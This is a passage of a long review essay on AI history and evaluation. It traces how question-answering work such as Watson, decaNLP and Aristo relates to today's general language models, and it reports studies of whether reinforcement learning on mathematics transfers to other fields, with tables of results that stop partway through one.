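*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review, agrees with Orr and Kang that commercial and competitive dynamics shape these tests. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from a Max Planck Institute in Germany, gives a more favorable account of the overall record, saying that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." AI researchers put the test questions online for everyone to use, although statisticians would have kept them private, and the field still advanced quickly.

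### Promoting an old result to ancestor

The AI effect also has an opposite, in which the success of a new system leads people to elevate an older one as its ancestor. AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network that Yann LeCun had built in 1989. In the early 2000s most researchers preferred other methods, and a historian writing then could reasonably have treated LeNet as a sideline. After AlexNet succeeded in 2012, people came to see LeNet as a founding work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy revisited LeNet in 2022, 33 years after it was built, and concluded that little had changed except the scale. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in LeNet.

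LeNet deserved to be counted as a milestone because AlexNet's builders adopted its design. Other works are counted only because they resemble something that came later. *The history of AI* (Mucci, Finio and Downie, 2024), a timeline on IBM's website, includes *Gulliver's Travels*, in which scholars write books by turning the handles of an engine full of wooden word blocks. Mucci and colleagues say that Swift's satire anticipates text generation by algorithm. Perhaps it does, but the people who built language models did not get their designs from Swift.

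Chess has lost and then regained standing as a model for AI research. In 2011 Ensmenger wrote that computer chess had had no "second act" after minimax. Some researchers then hoped that Go would be a better fruit fly for AI research, since deep search alone played it poorly, and AlphaGo proved them right. It used neural networks to pick out promising moves, which is close to what Shannon had wanted for chess. AlphaZero then brought the method back to chess. In an essay on AlphaZero, Kasparov called chess "a Drosophila of reasoning" and said that its role as a laboratory of cognition had not ended. But the method that revived chess came from Go, so AlphaZero's success doesn't make decades of minimax programs useful in retrospect.

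### Watson in retrospect

On its page about Watson, IBM calls the system an important step toward machines that understand everyday questions and credits it with a "far-reaching impact on industry and society". The examples include customer service, weather forecasts and satellite images of water use, but nothing about medicine, where Watson did poorly. IBM also says that roughly 70% of the world's financial institutions use Watson, but by then Watson was a brand name for many products, so the figure doesn't measure how far the quiz-show technology spread.

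The timeline on IBM's website begins differently. Mucci and colleagues open by presenting GPT-1, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all from OpenAI, as the fulfillment of an ancient dream. They don't mention any IBM question-answering system in that opening.

Journalists have been less enthusiastic. Axios' *Looking back at Watson's 2011 "Jeopardy!" win* (2021) describes the match as one of the first times Americans could watch an AI system process natural language, but says the field still had far to go. TV Insider concluded in 2026 that Watson did not change the game for AI, citing IBM's later missteps and noting that Amazon, Microsoft and Google overtook the company. But a company can lose a market that its research helped to create, so IBM's business troubles are weak evidence about whether later developers used anything from Watson.

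In 2021 Ferrucci played Watson down, telling Axios that it was "making linguistic predictions" without any deep interpretation. By then he was running a start-up, Elemental Cognition, that focused on comprehension and not on "what's the next word". Models trained to predict the next word have since become the most general AI systems, so someone could now wrongly quote the same remark to make Watson sound like their forerunner. But Watson predicted which candidate answer was right, and it did not learn language by predicting text.

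Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label for the varied projects in their 1955 funding proposal, and she says people still use it to lump together programs that fold proteins, play chess and translate. The label makes these separate systems, each built for its own purpose, look like a single system that can do all these tasks and learn flexibly. On this view, asking whether Watson was a step toward today's AI already assumes that the two belong to the same history.

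Bender also distinguishes three meanings researchers give to "generalization". It can mean that a system works on data it hasn't seen before, that an algorithm suits many tasks even though each system trained with it does only one, or that an algorithm learns as flexibly as people do. She considers the third a far more problematic aim. Watson generalized to new clues, and AlphaZero's algorithm suited three games, but neither system could learn as flexibly as people do.

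Bender is right that a shared name doesn't prove a shared technology, and her claim that the systems are all separate is correct for Watson, Deep Blue and protein-folding programs. It fits language models badly, because a single model can do many different tasks with the same technology.

### What a solved problem is worth

Mathematicians took up a similar dispute in 2026. In June, Michael Harris (2026) warned in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that industry publicity about AI milestones was distorting people's picture of what mathematics is for. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a declaration shortly after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. One of them, Terence Tao (2026), posted the declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in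 Mathematics*, and it drew more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

The Fields medalists accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. According to a summary by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they regard famous problems as landmarks. Solving one usually meant someone had found a new idea, which others then explained and simplified until students could learn it. Solutions are therefore both a tool for reaching understanding and a proxy for it. The medalists fear that if companies produce true-or-false verdicts faster and faster, they could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop.

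This is close to McCarthy's complaint about chess. In both cases experts valued a task for what people would have to learn to do it, and then someone found a way to do it without people learning much. But unlike a chess victory, which is worth little in itself, a proof settles a question for good, and people can still study it for ideas. The systems now solving these problems are also often general models, so their successes are much better evidence of broad ability than Deep Blue's was. The medalists' dispute is about what the achievements are worth to mathematics, and they could be entirely right about that even if the achievements are still milestones for AI.

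Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before. They accept proofs that rely on computers, and a classification theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He says groups of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs in the same way. That is plausible if enough of them have the time and a reason to do it, but the medalists doubt that they will.

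### What relabeling cannot change

Nearly everyone in these disputes has something at stake. IBM had products to sell, DARPA's managers had to show results, and Nguyen works for a company that builds the systems he defends. Among the critics, Ferrucci was promoting a rival approach, and mathematicians have careers to protect. These interests are a good reason to check what they say, but they don't prove that any of them is wrong.

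Some of their claims are easy to check. Anyone can compare the two programs to see whether AlexNet reused LeNet's design, and an experiment can test whether training on shogi helps a network play Go. Neither answer depends on how IBM advertised Watson or whether journalists dismissed it.

Claims that a test predicts general ability are more vulnerable to relabeling, because they depend on what people count as general ability. People can make any test seem to have failed as a predictor by redefining the term after every success, or to have succeeded by defining it loosely enough. Researchers can avoid this by naming in advance the other tasks that would show general ability, then checking whether systems that do well on the questions also do well on those tasks.

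## Whether today's general models descend from question-answering research

Reuse is the easiest sense of "foreshadow" to check, because researchers usually say in their papers what they built on. The papers behind today's general models show that question-answering research contributed training data, tests and, most importantly, the idea that one model could do many tasks if people stated each task in words. But the models' basic design came from machine translation, their main training method came from language modeling, and very little came from Watson.

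A citation alone is weak evidence of influence, since researchers also cite work they merely know about. The evidence is stronger when researchers state what they took from an earlier paper, and when their system would plausibly have looked different without it.

### Ten tasks as questions

By 2018 the leading SQuAD programs answered a question by marking where the answer started and ended in the paragraph. This worked only because every SQuAD answer is a stretch of the paragraph. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) argued that the programs' high scores depended on this format, so the programs could not necessarily answer questions in general.

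McCann and colleagues worked at the software company Salesforce. They made SQuAD one of ten tasks in a new benchmark, decaNLP, along with translation, summarizing news articles, judging whether a film review is positive, and six others. They turned every task into a question about a text, an idea they credited to a 2016 paper that one of them, Richard Socher, had helped write. Two of the conversions show how this worked:

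- **Translation.** The text is an English sentence, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?", and the answer is the German sentence.
- **Database search.** The text is a request, such as "Tell me what the notes are for South Australia". The question asks for its translation into SQL, a language for searching databases, and lists the table's columns. The answer is an SQL command that finds the notes.

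Before decaNLP, developers mostly built a separate program for each task. With decaNLP, they could specify the task in the question without changing the program.

The Salesforce model, called MQAN, adapted a method from SQuAD programs for comparing a question with a paragraph. But it could not only copy from the paragraph, because German words are rarely in an English text. For each word of an answer, it combined three sets of probabilities: *p*c for copying a word from the text, *p*q for copying one from the question, and *p*v for choosing one from a vocabulary of 50,000 words:

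*p* = γ*p*v + (1 − γ)[λ*p*c + (1 − λ)*p*q]

For each word, the model computed new values of γ and λ between 0 and 1. When classifying a film review, it should copy from the question, which contains the possible labels, "positive" and "negative". If γ is 0.1 and λ is 0.2, the vocabulary gets a weight of 0.1, the text 0.18 and the question 0.72. MQAN learned which source to use for each task from the examples alone. In the sampled answers, it produced German words only when translating into German.

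McCann and colleagues compared ten copies of MQAN, each trained on one task, with a single copy trained on all ten. They scored each task from 0 to 100 and added up the scores. These are the totals and four of the tasks:

| Task | Ten separate models | One joint model | One joint model, SQuAD first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions | 75.5 | 70.8 | 74.3 |
| Relations, such as who illustrated a book | 15.6 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
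| English to German | 25.5 | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| Database search | 72.6 | 62.0 | 58.7 |
| Total for all ten tasks | 586.1 | 562.7 | 571.7 |

The joint model scored within 4% of the ten separate models, with a tenth as many parameters. Training it on SQuAD alone before adding the other tasks brought it within 3%. The comparison slightly favors the separate models because someone has to pick the right one for each task.

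The totals combine very different results, though. The best joint model gained 19 points on relations but lost a combined 33.5 points on the other nine tasks, with its translation score falling by about half. Starting with SQuAD helped mostly with other questions about facts in a text. The gains on SQuAD and relations add up to more than the 9-point overall improvement, while translation and database search got worse. So in 2018 one model could do ten tasks, but it usually did them less well than separate models.

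In the most promising result, the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry" in the questions about reviews, and the model did only slightly worse, although it had never trained with those labels. It was therefore working out at least part of the task from the wording of the question.

### What GPT-2 took from decaNLP

OpenAI's GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, draws most clearly on this work. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) observe that a narrow system only has to estimate the probability of an output given an input, *p*(output | input). A general system may have to do different things with the same input, so it needs *p*(output | input, task). Other researchers had often built the task into the program's structure or its training procedure. Radford and colleagues cite McCann and colleagues for the alternative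 of writing the task, input and output as one sequence of words, and credit them with showing that a single model could learn many tasks from examples in this form.

They then argued that a language model could learn the same tasks without anyone preparing examples. Suppose a text consists of an instruction to translate into French, an English sentence and the French translation. Training for translation would score a model only on how well it predicts the French, while language-model training scores it on every word, including the French ones. A model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible.

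This is true in principle, but it doesn't determine how long the learning will take. In early experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large language models could learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with prepared examples.

Radford and colleagues had a good reason to accept slower learning. For a model meant to learn how to do tasks in general, a whole data set counts as just one example. The models of the time needed hundreds or thousands of examples to learn anything well, but the two most ambitious projects, one of them decaNLP, had used 10 and 17 tasks. They thought it would be very difficult to make enough data sets.

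GPT-2's developers collected just over 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had liked. Many of these pages happen to include examples of tasks. On one, a man who dislikes the word "perfume" says it is somewhat better in French and gives the word "parfum", which is an example of translation. GPT-2 learned to predict the text of such pages. On CoQA, a set of questions about documents, it then matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using any of CoQA's 127,000 training examples.

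The failures of question-answering systems also helped motivate work on more general ones. Radford and colleagues justified their search for a more general system by calling the systems of the time "narrow experts" and citing, among other examples, Jia and Liang's finding that an extra sentence could mislead SQuAD programs. They suspected that training on a single task and a single kind of data was a major cause of such failures.

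It's hard to say how much would have been different without decaNLP. OpenAI already had the first GPT, and researchers there and elsewhere had used language models for sentiment analysis and common-sense reasoning with little or no special training. Someone would probably have tried typing instructions into a large language model before long. But the GPT-2 paper acknowledges the idea it took from decaNLP, and that idea is central to its argument. This is the best evidence that question-answering research contributed something to general models.

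Only the idea carried over to GPT-2, which OpenAI built without MQAN's design and trained without the ten data sets. McCann and colleagues got the idea from other work on neural networks, and they do not cite Watson.

### From questions to instructions

Google's T5 also drew on decaNLP. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) list it first among the work that inspired them, ahead of GPT-2. They also gave the model text and trained it to produce text for every task, but they replaced decaNLP's questions with short labels naming the task. For translation, the model received "translate English to German: That is good." and was trained to produce "Das ist gut." It even rated how similar two sentences were by producing text such as "2.6". The model could have answered "hamburger" when the only valid answers were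 labels like "entailment", but the researchers never saw it give an invalid answer.

T5's developers also found that the wording of the task labels made little difference. This suggests that tasks did not need to be phrased as questions, at least for a model that then gets thousands of examples of each. The developers dropped decaNLP's rule that a single model must do all ten tasks, and mostly fine-tuned a separate copy of T5 for each task.

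In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) brought the approach back to question answering. Researchers had been building separate programs for each kind of question, such as multiple choice, yes or no, and questions whose answer is a phrase from a paragraph. Khashabi and colleagues further trained the largest version of T5 on eight sets of questions in four formats. They balanced the training so that the model used each set about equally often, although one had about 130,000 questions and another only 1,400. They did not label the questions by format, so the model had to infer the type of answer from the question itself.

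The resulting model did well on 12 datasets it had not trained on. Unlike MQAN, it also did about as well as models that specialized in a single dataset, eight of which were tested. Khashabi and colleagues attribute this partly to their narrower range of tasks, which were all questions. But their model also started from T5, which had already learned a great deal from general text, while MQAN started with little more than numerical representations of word meanings.

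UnifiedQA draws on decaNLP only indirectly. Khashabi and colleagues call decaNLP elegant but say it had a different goal. They built UnifiedQA on T5, so in this case a general model influenced question answering.

The next step was instruction tuning, which made models better at following requests. In 2021, Google researchers fine-tuned a large language model on more than 60 data sets rewritten as plain instructions, and called the result FLAN. They tested it on whole types of task left out of its training, and it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 data sets when neither model was given worked examples. The method is close to decaNLP's, because the question "What is the translation from English to German?" gives a model the same information as the instruction "Translate this into German."

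Question-answering data sets were a large part of FLAN's training. But when OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in 2022, it relied on requests like those its customers made, because customers wanted drafts and ideas more often than short facts, and academic data sets didn't represent that mix well.

### What came from translation and language modeling

Nearly all of these later models are transformers, a type of neural network that, as Raffel and colleagues note, was first shown to be effective for machine translation. A transformer's main component is self-attention, which replaces the numbers standing for each word with a weighted average of the numbers for the words around it. The network learns which words should get the most weight. For example, a transformer should give "councilmen" a large weight to represent "they" well in the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators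 a permit because they feared violence."

Question answering had a small part in this history too. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need*, lists reading comprehension among several tasks for which researchers had already used self-attention. But the transformer's developers designed and tested it for translation.

Pretraining came from language modeling. Radford and colleagues describe how researchers first reused lists of numbers that represented single words, then networks that represented words in context, and finally whole transformers. At each stage, a larger part of the new system came from training on general text. McCann and colleagues mention that some of them had used part of a translation network to improve programs that answered questions.

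To measure how much pretraining mattered, Raffel and colleagues trained a medium-sized version of T5 on individual tasks with and without it. In pretraining, the researchers removed 15% of the text from web pages, and the model had to fill in the gaps. The SQuAD scores are percentages, and the scores in the last two rows use a standard measure of translation quality.

| Test | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
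|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, exactly right answers | 50.3 | 80.9 |
| SuperGLUE, language understanding | 53.0 | 71.4 |
| English to Romanian | 24.0 | 27.7 |
| English to French | 39.8 | 39.8 |

Pretraining added 30 points on SQuAD, even though SQuAD already had tens of thousands of training questions. It made no noticeable difference for French, where the training set was very large. So most of the new models' ability to answer questions did not come from training on questions. This is the main reason to see general models as descendants of language modeling that adopted an idea from question answering.

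### Aristo as a test case

Aristo is the best case for checking whether question-answering research shaped general models or the reverse, because its developers worked on one question-answering milestone before and after pretrained language models arrived. The project goes back to 2003, when researchers in a pilot program funded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen translated 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into a formal language by hand. A larger project gave experts tools for entering knowledge, but its software never took in textbooks reliably or handled questions in ordinary English. In 2013 the Allen Institute for AI started again with school science, using programs that got most of their knowledge from text automatically.

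The team built a series of programs called solvers, each with its own way of choosing among the answers. One searched for a sentence that contained both the question and an answer. Another measured how strongly the words in the question and the answer go together, using the formula

PMI = log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))]

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that both words appear within the same ten-word stretch of text, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. Suppose "infections" and "microorganisms" each appear in one stretch out of 1,000. By chance alone, they would appear together in one out of a million. If they actually appear together in one out of 10,000, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is about 4.6. The solver uses such scores to choose "microorganisms" when a question asks what may cause infections.

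Other solvers connected facts in a diagram or checked whether retrieved sentences implied an answer. Between 2016 and 2019 the best score on the eighth-grade questions rose from 59.3% to 91.6%. Clark and colleagues tested each solver separately, which shows where most of the rise came from:

| Solver | Method | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TupleInference | Connects extracted facts | 61.4% | 35.4% |
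| IR | Searches for a matching sentence | 66.6% | 41.2% |
| ACME | Links words through scientific terms | 67.7% | 41.6% |
| Multee | Checks what sentences imply | 68.9% | 56.0% |
| PMI | Measures word association | 69.1% | 47.0% |
| AristoBERT | Pretrained language model | 86.6% | 75.5% |
| AristoRoBERTa | Pretrained language model | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| Whole system | Combines the solvers | 91.6% | 83.5% |

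After six years of specialized work, no solver had scored above 69% on the eighth-grade test. BERT came out in late 2018, and within a year a solver based on it and another, AristoRoBERTa, based on the similar RoBERTa, had both passed 86%. The whole system beat the best single solver by only four of the test's 119 questions, and on a harder set of science questions it did no better than AristoRoBERTa alone.

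The general method therefore led to the milestone. BERT's developers trained it on Wikipedia and thousands of books, without preparing it for science exams, and the Aristo team adopted it. A Japanese project with a similar aim, passing the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, had ended in 2016, partly because its developers could not get a machine to grasp meaning broadly enough. BERT, which might have helped, appeared two years later.

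The earlier work on Aristo was still useful, and the project's data and tests outlasted most of its methods. The language-model solvers used up to ten sentences that the old search solver had found for each question. Their training included about 88,000 English reading questions from Chinese schools and 9,000 science questions, and the Aristo team had built several of the science sets. Khashabi and colleagues, five of whom had worked on Aristo, later included two of the project's question sets in UnifiedQA's training.

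### What survives of Watson

Watson looked things up before answering and estimated how likely its answer was to be right. Both practices are easy to recognize in later systems.

In 2017, researchers from Stanford and Facebook built DrQA, which revived the practice of looking things up, now with neural networks. It searched Wikipedia for a few relevant articles, and a reading program trained on SQuAD then picked out the answer. The DrQA paper discusses DeepQA, an earlier system that also drew on databases and other sources. DrQA took the simpler approach of using only Wikipedia.

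In 2020 a team led from Facebook combined search with a language model that wrote its own answers, and called the method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system finds several passages and weighs the answer that each one supports:

*p*(answer | question) ≈ Σ *p*(passage | question) × *p*(answer | question, passage)

If the search gives two passages weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model would give a certain answer with probability 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second, the answer's total probability is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.69. Watson also pooled evidence from many passages, but with scorers that engineers wrote. RAG's developers trained the search and the writing together, so the system learned to find passages that led to right answers.

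The link from Watson to RAG is weak. The paper that introduced RAG's search component mentions Watson as an example of the complicated older systems that newer methods could simplify. Watson and RAG are more strongly connected through the TREC contests, where systems were already retrieving documents and extracting answers in 1999, and where IBM learned to build them. DrQA and RAG were both tested on old TREC questions. RAG was also made to write *Jeopardy!* clues for given answers, but that idea came from the show and its archive of clues rather than from Watson.

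Aristo is the nearest thing to an heir. Clark and colleagues credit Watson with starting the recent progress in finding factual answers in text, and they describe their own work as continuing it. Their way of combining solvers also looks like Watson's. Each solver's score first becomes a probability, *c*, and the system then calculates

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + Σ β*c*))

It learns the weights, β, from questions with known answers. Suppose β₀ is −3 and two solvers have weights of 4 and 2. If the first gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.3, the sum is −3 + 3.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the confidence is about 0.77. But this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than either system, and Clark and colleagues do not say they got it from IBM.

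General models' confidence estimates have a different origin from Watson's. A language model is trained to assign a probability to every possible next word. Developers can use those probabilities to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, or train the model to respond "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. *Jeopardy!* players also have to judge their chance of being right when they decide whether to buzz, and weather forecasters were scoring their own probabilities by 1950. Similar problems lead people to similar solutions, so the resemblance to Watson is poor evidence that general models descend from it.

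### IBM and Ferrucci change course

Even IBM, which had more reason than anyone to build on Watson's technology, turned to language models. In May 2023 it announced watsonx, a set of tools for businesses to train and run AI models. Its main connection to the quiz-show winner was its name. Morris (2023), in *IBM brings back Watson as AI heats up*, called it a reboot that would compete with ChatGPT, and added that the original Watson had been too expensive to operate. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, promoted watsonx by saying that foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people can adapt to many uses, made AI much cheaper and easier to deploy.

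In Life Stories' *David Ferrucci Interview* (2024), Ferrucci said that people had hyped Watson as more than it was. He thought it could have helped a lot with search and managing documents, as language models do now, and called it "the beginning of that", though he added that it was not itself a language model. He is right that Watson was an early system for getting answers out of ordinary text. But the people who built language models did not begin with Watson, so their models do not descend from it.

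In the same interview he argued that language models combine language, logic and data, which AI systems should keep separate. In his design, a language model would handle conversation with people and extract facts from documents. A separate program would reason from those facts by exact rules, and people could trace each fact back to its source. His company, Elemental Cognition, sold systems built this way, so he had a commercial interest in the argument. The argument is still reasonable when mistakes have serious consequences and someone can write down the rules, as in checking whether a plan meets a list of requirements.

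Some of the best results since then partly fit Ferrucci's argument. AlphaProof paired a language model with a program that checked every step of a proof, and mathematicians now often use AI in the same way. But Ferrucci wanted the exact program to do the reasoning, while in these systems the language model usually does much of it and the exact program catches its mistakes.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

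The general models of 2025 and 2026 are still mostly transformers, and their developers still pretrain them on text, then add instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. They don't use MQAN's design or Aristo's older solvers. People do state tasks in ordinary words, as the decaNLP paper proposed, but they can now ask for nearly anything and rarely need to phrase it as a question about a text.

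Search is now a tool that models can use when needed. Chatbots search the web for recent events, and companies connect models to their own files so that answers are based on documents people can check. A model may search several times, changing its queries based on what it finds. Watson had to search for every clue because its knowledge was in its library, whereas a modern model stores much of that knowledge in its adjustable numbers. This is how the small Qwen model could answer two-thirds of *Jeopardy!* clues without looking anything up.

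## Whether training on questions in one field makes a model better in others

When DeepQA improved on *Jeopardy!* clues, it also improved on TREC questions, but engineers had rewritten much of it in the meantime. Language models allow a cleaner test of transfer, because researchers can train a model only on mathematics problems, without changing its design, and then check whether it has also become better at chemistry, programming or conversation.

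Training on questions in one field often helps a model in other fields. How much it helps depends on the training method and on what the model learned in pretraining. Some of the reported gains come from the model learning to format its answers so that the scoring program accepts them.

### Two ways to train on checkable questions

Mathematics problems are popular for this purpose because the answer is usually one number or expression, which a program can check against an answer key. Developers use them in two main ways.

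In supervised fine-tuning, the model gets a worked solution to each problem, often written by a larger model, and training makes each word of that solution more probable. The model thus learns to imitate the solution, even when it would have reached the right answer by a different method.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version called GRPO, the model tries each problem several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the average. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

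Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to write things it would never have written otherwise, including a teacher's irrelevant habits, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that developers had trained further for reasoning (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*). Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved in other fields, and the training method was the best predictor of which ones had.

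They used 12 benchmarks in three groups: mathematics, other reasoning, and "non-reasoning" tasks such as following instructions. To compare models, they defined a Transferability Index. The relative gain on a benchmark is

(new score − old score) / old score

and the index for a group is

(mean relative gain in the group / mean relative gain in mathematics) × 100%

An index of 50% means a model's scores in the group rose, proportionally, half as much as its mathematics scores. A negative index means those scores fell while its mathematics scores rose.

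Huan and colleagues list an index for nine supervised fine-tuned models, all of which got worse on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models got better. But seven of the nine started from versions that could already follow instructions, so they had more ability to lose. All six reinforcement-learning models started from base models, which have had only pretraining and have more room to improve.

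The controlled study removes this problem. Huan and colleagues started every version from the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and used about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and they kept only those with the right final answer. In one set, the larger model thought at length before answering, and in the other it didn't. For reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each problem. These are the percentages correct:

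| Benchmark | Base model | Fine-tuned, long solutions | Fine-tuned, short solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| AIME 2024, contest problems | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025, contest problems | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500, mixed problems | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad problems | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
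| **Other reasoning** | | | | |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA, healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | | |
| CoQA, conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
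| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval, spotting made-up content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The reinforcement-learning model improved on all 12 benchmarks. Each of the fine-tuned models improved on five and got worse on seven. The paper reports an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0, which is still higher than the better fine-tuned model's 45.3.

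#### How much one benchmark contributes

The reinforcement-learning model's relative gains on non-reasoning tasks were 1.820 on CoQA, 0.093 on MC-TACO, 0.012 on IFEval and 0.140 on HaluEval, a mean of 0.516. Its mean relative gain in mathematics was 1.759. Dividing 0.516 by 1.759 gives an index of 29.3%, which looks like substantial transfer from mathematics to ordinary language tasks.

Nearly all of the gain on non-reasoning tasks comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the mean gain is 0.082 and the index is only about 4.6%.

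The base model's score of 10.0 on CoQA is suspiciously low. CoQA asks fairly simple questions about a passage, and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, scored respectably on it. Since the base model can solve 60% of the MATH500 problems, it probably answered many of the CoQA questions correctly but in a form that the scoring program rejected. If so, much of the gain came from better-formatted answers.

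ACPBench similarly raises the index for other reasoning, from about 15% without it to about 84% with it, when recalculated from the table (the paper prints 79.6%). All three trained models scored between 65 and 70 on ACPBench, so it also provides little evidence about which method is better.

Another weakness of the index is that it divides by the gain in mathematics. The model fine-tuned on short solutions has a non-reasoning index of −250%, and the one fine-tuned on long solutions has −41%. Yet the first model's scores fell less, by 45% on average compared with 65%. Its index is much worse only because it had barely improved at mathematics.

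The contrast between the two training methods remains after these corrections. Without CoQA, the index of the model fine-tuned on long solutions is still about −37%. But the broad improvement on non-reasoning tasks mostly disappears. The table supports the narrower conclusion that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with science questions and programming and did not harm the other abilities tested.

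The harm from fine-tuning may be less serious than it looks. Each HaluEval question has two options, so guessing would get about half right. The fine-tuned models got 2% to 3% right, which suggests that they usually failed to give a usable answer.

Huan and colleagues found evidence of what had gone wrong by comparing each trained model's choice of words with the base model's. They asked the models for a resignation email to a boss. In the reinforcement-learning model's response, only 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) had changed rank among the base model's preferred choices. In a fine-tuned model's response, 158 had, including "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". The fine-tuned model had learned to deliberate in a way that suits contest problems, and it did this even when writing a simple email.

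The study can't show that the method alone caused the difference, because the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's adjustable numbers, was 50 times as high for supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning at a lower rate might have done less damage. Still, later experiments with other settings suggest a similar difference. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes training a smaller Qwen model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 83% to 88% after reinforcement learning but was 82% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The base model already gave its GSM8K answers in the right form, so the gain was probably real, although it was from one kind of mathematics to another.

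### Which fields benefit

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5 to 82.9, though the problems contained almost no programming. Its score on GPQA's science questions stayed at 43.4. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 mathematics solutions instead cut the GPQA score to 10.1 and also lowered the model's score on MATH500, a mathematics test.

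Better formatting explains little of the improvement in mathematics in this case. On MATH500, the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, while the share with correct reasoning but the wrong format fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%.

Yin and colleagues also trained the same base model on ordinary chat requests, which have no answer key. A reward model, which is a separate network trained on people's preferences, scored each response. These are some of the results:

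| Test | Base model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME, average of three years | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| GPQA | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval, quality of open-ended answers | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Chat training improved MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did, so most of the gain seems not to depend on the subject of the questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may detect correct reasoning, which could explain part of the result. Mathematics training had a clear advantage only on the hardest contest problems.

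Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Mathematics training made the model much better at open-ended conversation, but it remained far behind the chat-trained version. Grading against an answer key doesn't reward clarity, tact or completeness, so a model is unlikely to learn these qualities from it.

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four subjects, again with Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 questions per subject. The logic questions were knights-and-knaves problems, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The puzzles came in 36 kinds. The table shows accuracy at the start and end of reinforcement learning.

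| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41 → 66 | 11 → 20 | 21 → 30 | 2 → 6 |
| Science | 42 → 63 | 10 → 37 | 22 → 26 | 2 → 4 |
| Logic | 36 → 61 | 8 → 22 | 21 → 98 | 3 → 6 |
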